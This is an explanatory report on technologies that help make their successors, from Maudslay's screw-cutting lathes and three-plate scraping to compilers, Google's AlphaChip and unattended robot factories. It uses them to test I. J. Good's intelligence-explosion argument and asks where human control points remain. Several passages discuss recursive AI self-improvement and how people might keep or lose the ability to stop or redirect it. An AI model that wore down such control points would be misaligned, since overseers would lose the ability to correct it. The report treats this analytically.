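# Technologies that improve themselves: which loops closed, and where people remained essential

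## What does it mean for an improvement loop to close?

Some technologies help make their own successors. Machine tools cut the parts of newer machine tools, compilers translate newer compilers, and engineers use computers to design the chips that go into the next computers. In a bootstrapping loop like these, people use a technology to make a better version of it, or of the tools that make it. Every such loop starts from a seed, a first tool or program that somebody made some other way. AI research is now partly a bootstrapping loop, because AI systems write code and run experiments for the models that will replace them. The older loops have a longer record to study, because they have been running for much longer, over two centuries in the lathe's case.

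Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe for cutting screws and used it to make a part for a better lathe. As the machine turned a metal bar, a long threaded rod called the lead screw drew the cutting tool along it, so any error in the lead screw would reappear in the screw being cut. To make an accurate lead screw, Maudslay first used an inclined knife to cut a thread in a blank of hardwood or soft metal. The Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay* explains that he then mounted this soft screw in the lathe as a temporary master and cut a permanent lead screw from harder steel.

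A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Some compilers also rearrange the code so that it runs faster. Since a compiler is a program, a programmer can run such a compiler on its own source code and get a faster compiler. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) uses this case to illustrate how self-improvement can stop.

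Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs, and trains its Gemini models on them. Its researchers also use an AI method, AlphaChip, to decide where blocks of circuitry should sit in parts of the next TPU. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* describes the exchange between its AI researchers and its chip engineers as a "continuous loop".

This report looks at the history of self-improving technologies because of an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them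 how to keep it under control.

Both Yampolskiy and the philosopher David Chalmers, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quote this passage, and both stop just before the proviso about docility.

Good's definition implies only that the machine could design a better one, though he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The definition leaves open how much better the next machine would be, what it would cost, how long it would take to make, and how much help that would require from the people who run mines and factories. Chalmers, in Yampolskiy's summary, covers part of this gap with the premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next system. Lathes and compilers can't settle whether a machine will outthink people, but they are relevant to this premise because we can check whether each technology that helped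 make its successor also made the next improvement easier.

### The steps of one round

Each round of an improvement loop has six steps. People or machines must choose a goal, propose a change, make the changed version, judge whether it is better, supply materials and energy, and repair whatever breaks. The judgment can come from a gauge, a test suite, a proof checker, a benchmark or a person, and it determines which version the next round starts from.

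Maudslay also made a model of a more advanced lathe for large screws, and the Science Museum Group's *Model of Henry Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe* describes how the work was divided. A labourer turned the screw with a capstan wheel. Gears carried the motion to the lead screw, which drew the tool along. A machinist set the depth of each cut with a micrometer handwheel and pulled the tool back while the machine reversed for another pass. The machine therefore did only part of the making step, guiding the tool, and people did everything else. People also had to supply the accuracy. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* notes that a lathe of Maudslay's design can transfer to the work only the accuracy that its builder put in.

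AlphaChip performs a different step, proposing the change. It treats layout as a kind of game, placing one component at a time on a blank grid. When the sixth-generation Trillium was the newest TPU, Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* reported that Google used the method for a limited set of blocks and that human developers still did most of the work.

Ideas for improving a technology often come from building and using the previous version. The first ARM processor worked the first time a factory made it, in April 1985. According to the University of Maryland's *History of the Development*, designing that chip and then writing programs for the samples showed the engineers where the instruction set (the list of basic operations a processor can carry out) could be improved. Computers did some of the evaluation in this project by running a simulator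 that tested the designs of the support chips, but the ideas for the next processor came from people's experience with the last one.

People who say a technology "designs itself" or "builds itself" usually mean only one or two of the six steps.

### Three senses of closing

In the weakest sense, called self-application, a loop closes when people use a tool to make its successor, no matter who does the other steps. Maudslay's lathe closed the loop only in this sense, because a labourer turned the wheel and a machinist worked the slide.

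A stronger sense is unattended operation, in which a full round runs without a human step. Compilers can do this. Once a programmer has written the source code and chosen speed as the goal, a short script can compile the compiler with itself, time the result and repeat. People still keep the power on and replace failed disks, but a round takes only minutes and doesn't include that work. An unattended loop can still stop improving. Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more passes the gain reaches zero, a fixed point where another round produces the same compiler. His percentages are illustrative, not measured, but with them the first two passes would give a combined gain of about 24%, which is nearly the whole gain.

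In the strongest sense, a loop closes when each round of improvement makes the next one larger or easier to achieve. Yampolskiy describes such a system as one that "gets better at getting better". He excludes gains from buying more of the same memory or faster processors, because these leave the system no better at improving itself, but engineering a faster type of memory would count.

AlphaChip suggests that a loop can compound without running unattended. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the method practises on blocks from earlier chips, gets better and faster as it solves more layouts, and has provided more of the floorplan with each TPU generation. Layout is one step in chip design, and people still do most of the rest. This is also the developer's own account, and improvements in layout do not show that the gains from one chip to the next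 are growing.

A definition of compounding that one could actually test comes from a Google DeepMind researcher, Peter Sunehag. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls it positive recursive gain. Let r₁ be a system and r₂ its successor. Let w(r) be the least work that system r needs in order to achieve an improvement of some fixed size, with a fixed allowance of outside information. Then there is positive recursive gain if r₁ really helped to produce r₂, so that altering some part of r₁ would have altered the production of r₂, and if

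w(r₂) < w(r₁)

The successor also passes if it can achieve a larger improvement than r₁ could with the same work and information. Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue down a chain of successors while the evaluator, the system's boundary and the rule for counting work stay the same.

Sunehag measures each improvement against the system that produced it. This matters because a fixed target, such as a given benchmark score, can get easier to reach while the next comparable improvement gets no easier. The compiler fails the test on this point. After the first pass it does the same work faster, but running it on itself again will never produce a second 20% improvement. Sunehag sets w to infinity in cases like this, where no run can succeed.

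Under this definition, if work comes in whole steps and the first system needs w₀ of them, the work needed for an improvement of a fixed size can fall at most w₀ − 1 times. A longer chain has to move on to larger improvements or change the allowance of information or work.

Sunehag distinguishes recursive gain from faster progress. He stresses that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each comparable advance takes more work than the last, because more work is going in. He cites GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which reported 7.38 billion saved code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. He also counts human and machine work separately, since they can move in opposite directions. A laboratory may well be progressing faster if its researchers spend fewer hours on each improvement while its machines use far more computation,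 but it has recursive gain only when measured by researchers' hours, not by computation.

### Why a person is in the loop

A person may do a step because no machine can. In Good's example of a chess player working with a computer, the player was more imaginative and the computer was faster and more accurate at routine calculation. Good added that much of the imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, so he did not expect this division to last. In AI research, the usual candidate for an ability that only people have is research taste, which is judgment about which problems matter and which results to trust.

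A person may also remain in the loop because they are cheaper than a machine. The labourer at Maudslay's capstan was probably there to save money, since steam engines already drove machinery by 1800. Good reports that B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good accepted this economic argument for a machine of ordinary ability, but replied that if anyone could build one, twice the money would probably buy a machine of far greater ability, and the comparison with wages would then be quite different.

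People also do some steps because a rule says a person must. A law might require a human signature, or a company might forbid its AI systems to start a training run without approval. Sunehag argues for this kind of arrangement, in which developers train AI agents to leave authority over agreements, commitments and project priorities with their human users, while the agents do extensive work within a mandate the users have approved. Much of his case concerns where a society of agents might direct its work if it set its own priorities, and it doesn't depend on agents being bad at setting them.

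As machines improve, they can do more of the work that only people could do, and as they get cheaper, people lose their cost advantage. Only a deliberate decision to keep the loop open is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on what the machines can do. Chalmers allows for such a decision in his version of Good's argument. Every premise holds only "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include people deciding that an intelligence explosion would be bad and preventing the research.

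A human control point is a step at which a person can in practice stop or redirect the process, whether or not the work needs that person. Requiring such a step by rule doesn't guarantee that it will last, because people can repeal the rule, or keep it on paper and approve whatever the machine produces. A signature from somebody who can no longer follow what they are signing hardly counts as a control point.

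In ordinary work, the reasons for keeping a person involved overlap. An engineer who reviews a program before release may be there because she catches errors that no tool catches, because her time costs less than building such a tool, and because company policy requires a reviewer. Nobody has to identify which reason keeps her there until a good, cheap reviewing machine is available.

### What the slow steps cost

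If machines take over most of a round and do their part far faster, the whole round speeds up by less than their part does, because the rest takes as long as before. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, used this reasoning to argue against computers that relied on many processors working side by side. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were for managing data, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. Special-purpose machines might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third. From these figures, he put the upper limit at five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors did the rest.

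His paper contains no equation. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern form, which with slightly different letters is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that machines accelerate, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The speed-up is the old total time divided by the new total time.

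If machines take over 90 days' worth of a 100-day round (p = 0.9) and do it 100 times faster (s = 100), their part takes 0.9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the round takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9.2 (100 / 10.9). The people's tenth of the work now fills 92% of the time. As s grows, the round shrinks toward 10 days and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p), which here is 10. If machines instead take over 99 of the 100 days at the same hundredfold speed, the round falls to just under 2 days, a speed-up of about 50.

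Because p is a share of time, a laboratory that automates nine of its ten tasks has a small p if the tenth took most of the time.

The formula also assumes that people and machines take turns. If their work overlaps perfectly, the round takes as long as the slower of the two (Sunehag's bound). In the example, this saves less than a day.

A more serious assumption is that the job stays the same size. In a note printed with the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel remarks that scaling up the problem can shrink the sequential part to a negligible level. A research group with a hundred times the capacity for experiments might run a hundred times as many for each decision its researchers make, instead of finishing the old number sooner. The benefit depends on how much the researchers learn from the extra experiments, which Amdahl's law does not account for.

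Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea he credits to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and, in its most succinct form, to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems then take over the design of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop the process at some point.

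If a tenth of each original two-year cycle goes to something that faster computers do not shorten, such as building a factory or waiting for a person to decide, the doublings take 2 years, then about 13 months, then 8, then 5, approaching 2.4 months each. The series no longer adds up to a finite date. Speed eventually doubles about ten times as often as it did at first, but no more often than that until somebody finds a way to shorten the remaining tenth.

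## How did imprecise lathes make more precise ones?

A lathe passes on the errors of its bed and slides as well as those of its lead screw. Bars also bend under the cutting tool, and metal warps as it heats. In *Methods of Machine Shop Work*, Halsey (1914) described how errors build up when machines make parts for each other. In his example, a machinist cuts gears on a milling machine whose own gearing is slightly uneven. He mounts those gears on a lathe, uses them to cut a screw, and fits that screw to the milling machine to cut the next gears. Errors that are harmless at first add together, so the work gets worse with each cycle.

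But machine work got much better. In *English and American Tool Builders*, Roe (1916) reports that James Watt complained of an 18-inch steam cylinder that was three-eighths of an inch out of round at its worst place. Roe writes that by 1850 machine shops had much the same equipment as those of his own day, and that most of the change had come between 1800 and 1840. So at some point in the loop, people must have added accuracy that the machines did not have.

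Halsey called this precision workmanship, broadly meaning work that is very accurate without relying on the accuracy of similar earlier work. It began with flat surfaces, because every other kind of precision work needs them.

### Three plates

A surface plate is a flat slab of iron that machinists use as a reference. To make one without already having one, a worker starts with three slabs, A, B and C, planed as flat as the available machine can make them. In Halsey's version, each plate stands on three feet, so it rests the same way on any bench and doesn't bend differently each time someone moves it.

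The worker spreads a thin layer of red lead or Prussian blue on plate A and rubs plate B against it, which leaves pigment on B's high spots. He shaves those spots down with a hand scraper. After repeating this several times, he puts the pigment on B and scrapes A. Eventually the two plates touch all over, but they are almost certainly not flat, because a slight bulge in one will fit a matching hollow in the other, and rubbing them together will not reveal it.

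So he sets B aside and scrapes C, but not A, until the two fit. B and C now both fit A, so they have the same shape. When he puts them together, they leave a gap in the middle if both are hollow and rock if both bulge. He scrapes both by about the same amount until they fit, refits A to one of them, and repeats the process until any two of the three fit.

Let a be the height of plate A's surface above a perfect plane at some point, and b and c the heights at the matching points of the other two. Where two plates touch all over, a bulge in one fills a hollow in the other, so the three comparisons give

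a = −b, b = −c, a = −c

The first two equations make a equal to c, and the third makes a equal to −c. Only zero satisfies both, so a, b and c are all zero. With two plates there is only the first equation, which errors of any size can satisfy.

Suppose plate A bulges by 4 ten-thousandths of an inch in the middle. B and C, fitted to A, are each hollow by 4, so placed together they have a gap of 8 between them. To close it, the worker has to scrape a total of 8 off their rims. If he takes 4 from each, both plates are flat. If he misjudges and takes 5 from B and 3 from C, B is left with a bulge of 1 and C with a hollow of 1. They fit each other again, but the error is a quarter of what it was. He doesn't need to know the size of the error, as long as he divides the scraping roughly equally. Halsey says that repeating the cycle a few times, if done intelligently, leaves no error that anyone can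 find.

The equations leave out that the worker has to turn a plate over to lay it on another, which swaps its left and right. This matters if the plates are twisted. If three square plates, lying face up, each have high north-east and south-west corners and the other two low, turning one over sideways puts its high corners on the low corners of the plate beneath. Every pair fits, even though none of the plates is flat. A twist of size k has height kxy at a point x across and y up from the centre. Turning the plate over changes x to −x, so the upper plate's error becomes −kxy and cancels the lower one's. If the worker then gives the upper plate a quarter turn, high corners meet high corners, and the mismatch is 2kxy, twice the twist of either plate. He therefore has to compare the plates at 90 degrees as well as straight on.

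Scraping mattered as much as the third plate. Workers had previously finished plates by grinding them together with abrasive powder. Chest of Books' *Finishing Of Surface Plates* explains that this generally makes one plate convex and the other concave. The two plates then fit each other even though neither is flat. A scraper, by contrast, removes metal only where the dye has marked it.

Machinists didn't have to repeat this process for every plate. Charles Holtzapffel, a London lathe maker who published a manual of the trade in the 1840s, advised them to set aside one finished plate and copy it. He writes in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers* that copying a good standard is considerably less trouble than making three from scratch.

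Accuracy passed from the plates into the machines. A planer cuts flat surfaces by sliding the work under a tool, and its guides determine how straight it cuts. Halsey points out that if builders cut the guides of each new planer on an existing one, errors would accumulate without limit over the generations. So although machines made most of each new planer, builders scraped its guides by hand against a true straight edge. Every planer therefore started at the same standard, without the errors of the previous one, and its work was only one step removed from hand scraping.

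### Maudslay or Whitworth?

Joseph Whitworth, who became the leading British toolmaker of the mid-nineteenth century, worked in Maudslay's shop in the 1820s. In his own account, quoted in *Joseph Whitworth* (Grace's Guide), he switched from grinding to scraping, realized that two matching plates might still be curved, and "got over this difficulty by taking a third surface". He did the work at his lodgings and described the method in a paper to the British Association in 1840. Halsey accepts this account and dates precision work from that paper.

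James Nasmyth, another of Maudslay's men, remembered it differently. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*, he wrote that Maudslay's workers made standard plates three at a time and finished them with hard steel scrapers, and that he believed the method was "a very old mechanical 'dodge'". His account may not be reliable, though. *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (Cantrell and Cookson, 2002) notes that he arrived in 1829, after Whitworth had left, so what he saw may have included Whitworth's improvements. There are also stories of bad feeling between the two men. The same book suggests that Maudslay may have set Whitworth the problem, and that Maudslay's plates were less accurate than those Whitworth later made.

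The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, describes Whitworth as "following Maudslay" in matching three plates, which seems the most likely account. The three-way comparison was probably known in Maudslay's shop, and Whitworth made it reliable with dye and scraping, then publicized it.

### Where the first good screws came from

A precise screw is harder to make from scratch than a flat plate. Its thread has to advance evenly and by the right amount per turn, and that amount depends on a standard of length outside the workshop.

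In the 1770s, the London instrument maker Jesse Ramsden needed a very even screw for his dividing engine, a machine for marking the scales on surveying and navigational instruments. He built a separate machine just to cut the screw. Before the dividing engine, each maker relied on marks he had made in the past, which themselves came from earlier marks (Ptak, 2011). Ramsden's engine had a large wheel with 2,160 teeth, and each turn of the screw moved the wheel by one tooth, a sixth of a degree. Unlike a straight scale, the wheel returns to its starting point, after 2,160 turns of the screw, so the errors in its tooth spacing must add up to zero, which provides a check.

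Maudslay's inclined knife got round the need for a master screw. As the cylindrical blank turned, the blade drew it along, and the angle of the blade set the advance per turn:

pitch = π × diameter × tan(angle)

Maudslay set the angle with a large graduated wheel. A small error in the angle would make the whole thread slightly too coarse or too fine, but not uneven. Differences in the cylinder's hardness or thickness could still make it uneven, so he cut hundreds of screws and chose the best for his first screw-cutting lathe, a few years before 1800.

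That lathe held its cutting tool in a slide rest, a carriage that ran on straight guides. On most lathes of the time, workers still held the tool by hand. Cantrell and Cookson trace a form of the slide rest to the fifteenth century and credit Maudslay with refining it and insisting on its use throughout his works.

At first Maudslay needed a different lead screw for each pitch. Then he added change gears, interchangeable wheels that connected the spindle turning the work to the lead screw. His lathe of about 1800 had a lead screw with 30 threads to the inch and 28 wheels with between 15 and 50 teeth. With a 15-tooth wheel on the spindle and a 50-tooth wheel on the lead screw, the work turned 50/15 times for each turn of the lead screw, so the lathe cut 30 × 50/15 = 100 threads to the inch. Maudslay could now concentrate on making one good lead screw and use it to cut the other pitches.

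He improved that screw by averaging. Chest of Books' *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws* describes how he geared two guide screws together, joined their nuts with a bar, and let the middle of the bar move the tool. Suppose that at one point the first screw moves its nut 6 thousandths of an inch too far, while the second leaves its nut 2 thousandths short. The middle of the bar is off by (6 − 2)/2 = 2 thousandths. If the errors at another point are −3 and +5, the middle is off by 1 thousandth. The tool follows a more even path than either screw would give it, and the new screw can serve as a guide for the next. Maudslay also turned guide screws end for end, so a thread that grew gradually coarser in one direction grew finer in the other.

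A long nut also averages the errors in a screw's thread, because it bears on many threads. Maudslay cut a screw five feet long with 50 threads to the inch and fitted it with a foot-long nut, which engaged 600 threads. If each thread were out of place by about 0.001 inches, at random and independently of the others, their average would be out by about 0.001/√600, or 0.00004 inches. Neighbouring threads on a real screw share errors, so the true gain was smaller. Still, makers of astronomical instruments used the screw to divide scales, and according to Cantrell and Cookson it won a government award of £1,000.

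Averaging cannot correct an error that all the screws share. If every guide screw is one part in a thousand too coarse, a screw made by averaging them will be too, however smooth it is. To correct this, a machinist needs to compare the screw with something that doesn't share the error.

Halsey describes how a Professor Rogers made this correction on his own lathe. He laid a scale divided into inches along the bed and fixed a microscope to the carriage. He gave the screw the number of turns that should have moved the carriage one inch, then twisted the nut slightly until the microscope's cross hair met the line on the scale. Repeating this for each inch gave him the outline of a metal template. When the lathe was cutting, a lever on the nut followed the template and gave the nut the same twists. With a screw of 10 threads to the inch, correcting an error of a thousandth of an inch takes a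 hundredth of a turn of the nut, or 3.6 degrees. Britain's National Physical Laboratory later used the same device to cut screws with errors under a ten-thousandth of an inch in a foot.

In the 1880s the American physicist Henry Rowland wanted an even better screw, for a machine that ruled thousands of lines to the inch on metal plates used to split light into its colours. His article on the screw for the ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica starts from the principle that "no workmanship is perfect; the design must make up for its imperfections". He ground the thread inside a long nut charged with abrasive, tightening the nut as the high places wore away and reversing it to prevent a pattern of wear. He also avoided any rigid connection between the finished screw's nut and the carriage it moved, because it would have passed on the wobble that every screw has.

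### How accurate were they?

The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* gives the accuracy of the museum's Maudslay lathe as "several thousandths of an inch". The lathe may be later than the title suggests, since Grace's Guide's *Henry Maudslay* cites a 1936 article that attributes it to Whitworth and dates it to about 1828. Maudslay checked work with a bench micrometer, a screw-driven measuring instrument with scales that read to a ten-thousandth of an inch. He called it the Lord Chancellor because it settled disputes. The National Physical Laboratory tested it in 1918 and found small errors over short lengths, which it attributed to springiness, but thought the instrument extraordinarily accurate for its age.

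Whitworth's measuring machine, exhibited in 1851, could in theory measure much more finely. A screw with 20 threads to the inch moved a flat steel face. A worm gear with 200 teeth turned the screw, and the wheel that drove the worm had 250 divisions, so one division moved the face by 1/(20 × 200 × 250) of an inch, or one millionth. The operator placed a thin piece of steel with parallel faces between the object and the moving face, then lifted it and let go. If there was any slack, the piece fell. Research Press reproduces a description in which turning the wheel by a single division determined whether the piece fell or stayed up.

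That is a measure of sensitivity, and it gives little evidence of whether an inch on the machine was really an inch. An 1877 book about the machine, quoted in the Royal Society's *Millionth measuring machine*, calls it "rather a machine for comparison than for simple measurement". Halsey reports that in the same year the American toolmaker John Richards tried to establish gauge sizes with an imported Whitworth machine and found it too inaccurate. Early Whitworth gauges were also inconsistent with one another. Two plugs placed side by side would be too large or too small for a ring that was supposed to equal their sum. Whitworth had made his name with a method that needed no outside standard, but he had more trouble with lengths.

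### The hand and the eye

People had to choose which plates to compare and in what order, and which of hundreds of screws to keep. They also had to judge the results by sight and touch. Holtzapffel recommended a paper screen to keep glare off the bright metal so that the worker could see the small patches of dye, and he told readers to judge a straight edge by the line of light beneath it and by how it dragged under the fingers. The worker then removed a little metal at a time with short strokes.

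Mechanics could judge fits by feel more finely than most shops could measure them. Halsey writes that before micrometers became common, mechanics scoffed at the idea of a thousandth of an inch as a real dimension. When someone measured their work, they turned out to have been making closer fits than that for years. Their skill was tacit knowledge, which people can use and teach at the bench but cannot fully write down. Toolmakers still scrape some precision surfaces by hand.

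Dave Gingery, a hobby machinist in Springfield, Missouri, went through much of the same sequence in his garage in the twentieth century. According to *Bootstrapping the Industrial Age*, an essay on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, Gingery began with a foundry made from a bucket of sand and a coffee can of burning charcoal. He melted scrap aluminium in it, cast the parts of a lathe in wet sand and finished them with hand tools. He used the rough lathe to make parts for a drill press. He kept replacing pieces of the lathe with better ones made on the two machines, and then he made a milling machine.

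Kelly says Gingery's shop could produce machines more precise than itself, but he gives no measurements. He also admits that Gingery cheated a little by using motors, nuts, bolts and sheet metal from an industrial society's junk.

Gingery's lathe made parts for a better lathe, as Maudslay's had, so the self-application loop closed in both workshops. Any new accuracy had to come from comparing a part with something else and correcting it, because the lathe could not become more accurate by copying itself. Gingery decided which part of the lathe to replace next and when the new one was good enough.

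## How much of machine building have machines taken over?

In the mid-twentieth century, a machinist at a general-purpose machine tool still worked much as Maudslay's men had, reading a drawing and turning handwheels. Numerical control replaced the manual turning with movements specified by a list of numbers.

Numerically controlled machine tools began with work on helicopter blades. In 1947 the manufacturer John Parsons and his colleague Frank Stulen needed templates for checking the curved outline of rotor blades. According to the American Precision Museum's *John T. Parsons*, they calculated a series of positions on an IBM multiplier, a punched-card calculating machine, and then set a boring mill to each position by hand. When Parsons learned that Lockheed was planning an aircraft with weight-saving pockets sculpted into its parts, he persuaded the US Air Force to pay for a machine that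 would follow calculated positions by itself. MIT joined as a subcontractor in 1949, later took over the contract, and had a working milling machine of this kind in 1952.

### From a drawing to motor commands

A programmer first breaks the outline of a part into short straight moves. A straight move of length L departs from an arc of radius R by about L²/(8R) at its middle. If the part has a circular edge with a radius of 2 inches and an error of a thousandth of an inch is acceptable, each move can be about 0.126 inches long, and the full circle takes about 100 moves. The programmer also has to shift the whole path outward by the radius of the cutter, because the numbers specify the position of the cutter's centre.

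The controller turns each move into electrical pulses. If one pulse stands for a thousandth of an inch, a line that runs 3 inches along one axis and 4 along another needs 3,000 pulses for the first motor and 4,000 for the second. The line is 5 inches long, so at a cutting speed of 10 inches a minute the controller spreads both sets evenly over 30 seconds. The ratio between the two pulse counts sets the direction of the cut, and the pulse rate sets its speed.

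A servomechanism, a motor combined with a position sensor, drives each axis. *The Parsons–MIT–Air Force Project* explains that the MIT system compared each axis's measured position with its commanded position and corrected the difference as it went. If the table has moved 2.998 inches when it should have moved 3, the motor keeps turning. A numerically controlled machine can therefore correct some of its own errors while it works, which Maudslay's lathe could not. But it corrects only the errors its sensors detect, and a sensor on the table doesn't detect a bent or worn cutter.

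MIT's machine read its numbers from punched paper tape. Make's *Punch Tape Programmable Metal Mill from 1952* quotes an early description in which ten feet of tape ran the machine for about an hour. Calculating these numbers was slow, so programmers at MIT had a computer do most of the arithmetic. In their language, APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), a person uses English-like words to define the lines, circles and surfaces of a part, and states which of them the cutter should follow and on which side. The computer finds where these shapes meet, allows for the cutter's radius, divides the curves into short moves and produces the tape. In a film about APT, MIT (1959) showed a Boeing machine milling wing skins, which were well suited to this method, and reported that numerically controlled machines had reached aircraft factories about two years earlier.

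People still decided how to hold the metal, in what order to cut it and how fast. They now made many of these decisions in an office, before the job reached the shop floor.

### Recording the machinist instead

Engineers could also get instructions onto a tape by record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements so that it could repeat them, and nobody had to write down how he knew what to do. EBSCO's account of the period lists the method among several rivals to numerical control.

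The historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production*, argued that record-playback was equally promising and lost because it left control of production with skilled workers. In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, he connects the choice to a 1946 strike at General Electric, the largest in the company's history. Managers there saw record-playback's continued need for machinists to make the recordings as a defect, while numerical control promised to give management control. Noble also argues that numerical control performed poorly at first and cost more than small firms could afford, and that the military spent $62 million on development alone. The sociologist Earl Lundgren, who surveyed machine shops in the late 1960s, found that planning and control had moved from the shop floor to the office. This supports Noble's account of the effect of numerical control, but it can't establish the motive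 for choosing it.

The main reply to Noble's argument is that aircraft parts needed numerical control. A machinist can record only a path that he can steer. To follow a sculpted pocket, he would have to turn two or three handwheels at once, at changing rates, and the tape would record every hesitation. Parsons had started from calculated points because he wanted a calculated curve. This explains well enough why the Air Force paid for numerical control, but not why firms gave up record-playback for simpler parts, where Noble's argument seems stronger.

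Small firms did eventually adopt numerical control. In an exchange in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Ann Arbor, objected to Noble's case on the grounds that large bureaucratic plants had fewer than 10% of the installed machines and that numerical control was mainly a tool for small job shops. Fallows admired Noble's history but doubted his claim that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers. Norwegian law required firms to collaborate with workers when introducing computer-controlled machines, so there was more than one way to organize work with the technology.

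Record-playback also came back in robots. FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) promotes a range of robot arms that workers can program by "direct teaching", which means moving the arm through the job by hand. This works for picking up a box or loading a machine, where a few millimetres of wobble in the arm's path do no harm.

### Nights without staff

A machine that reads its own instructions needs a person only to load it, change its tools and deal with faults. FANUC, a Japanese company that sells numerical controllers, robots and machine tools, has spent decades removing those jobs from its own factories. It says it began unmanned machining at night in 1980. In 2002 it began using robot cells, in which robots load and unload a group of machine tools. These cells could run for 720 hours without staff.

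Industrial Automation India's *FANUC* (2026), a promotional article, still gives 30 days as the longest that the company's lines can run unattended. That limit has apparently not changed in more than twenty years, but FANUC has brought more of the work into such runs. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant opened in 2018 that machines robot parts in 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots. The robots pick raw castings out of a jumbled pile, and driverless carts move the parts between steps. If a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of stopping. A conveyor takes the finished parts to the robot factory next door. In 2024 the company moved the machining of its motor parts into one new factory and automated the process from the supply of materials to shipping, including some of the setup, such as changing the jaws that grip the parts.

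Assembly has been automated more slowly. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots assemble motors, amplifiers and the tool changers of milling machines, but workers and robots work side by side to assemble the spindles, the rotating shafts that hold the cutters. A worker and a robot also work together on heavy parts of the company's moulding machines. At Tsukuba, the company still finds it difficult to automate visual inspection and the inspection of screws.

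Even where FANUC tried to remove everyone, minor stoppages held it back. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* gives the history of a sheet-metal factory that has made robot cabinets since 2000 and was the company's first attempt to fully automate this work. Because of stoppages in the first building, engineers changed the layout and gave the robots cameras. In later buildings they added more inspection and removed troublesome cables. The goal for the newest version is to run compact equipment for long hours "with minimal staff".

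Although FANUC uses robots to build robots, the company as a whole still needs many people. It employed 6,327 in the year to March 2016 and 10,113 in the year to March 2025. These totals include engineers, sales staff and more than 2,300 service and support workers, so they don't measure how many people it takes to build a robot.

Other manufacturers opened similar factories in 2026. In July, the Japanese company Yaskawa began full operation of a new plant where AI-equipped robots assemble other robots. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) reports that letting the robots retry on their own raised their success rate at fastening screws from 99% to more than 99.9%. This improvement matters a great deal at night. If a product has 100 screws and failures are independent, a robot fastens them all without a failure 37% of the time at the lower rate and 90% at the higher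 one.

In September the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a humanoid robot plant in Liuzhou. *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that the plant can make 10,000 robots a year, at one every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year of single day shifts, so the plant can meet its planned output without running at night. The company advertises "robots building robots", but *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the robots as assisting with manufacturing, testing and storage.

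A machine-tool maker in Shenyang comes closer to the loop that Maudslay started. In *Visiting a "Lights-Out Factory"*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Wu and Hong (2026) saw more than ten large milling machines at work there at ten in the evening with hardly anyone in sight. Previously, one worker looked after one or two machines and loaded them by hand. A section head told the reporters that the automated line had raised productivity by 50%, and the company has converted three workshops. Wu and Hong also visited an iron-ore plant where robots patrol and sweep the floor while staff control production from a room two kilometres away.

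### What the staff do

According to an engineer who worked there, one company still needed people in production after trying for more than a decade to automate it fully. Its robotic cells, which contained machine tools, parts washers and measuring machines, often ran for six hours or more without anyone touching them. But once or twice a shift, an operator went in with a screwdriver to fit fresh carbide inserts, the small replaceable cutting edges, and then spent 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to the right size. That took between half an hour and two hours of an eight-hour shift, or 6% to 25% of the time.

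Other problems came without warning. Stringy metal chips tangled around the tool, sometimes every 15 minutes. Sometimes a chip got under a part and tilted it, or a part went into the measuring machine dirty, and the machine gave a false reading. The cell adjusted itself to the false reading and spoiled the next part or two. Software lost the measurements from a production run, and the staff had to measure 100 parts again. Driverless carts, bought to move parts between operations, stood unused for over ten years. The cells were still more productive than manual machining, since robots don't take breaks, and the company made good money from them.

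Measuring a dirty part is the most instructive of these faults. The loop relied on measuring machines to check the parts, and it made a correction in the wrong direction because the measurement was wrong. An operator who sees coolant smeared on the part knows not to trust the measurement.

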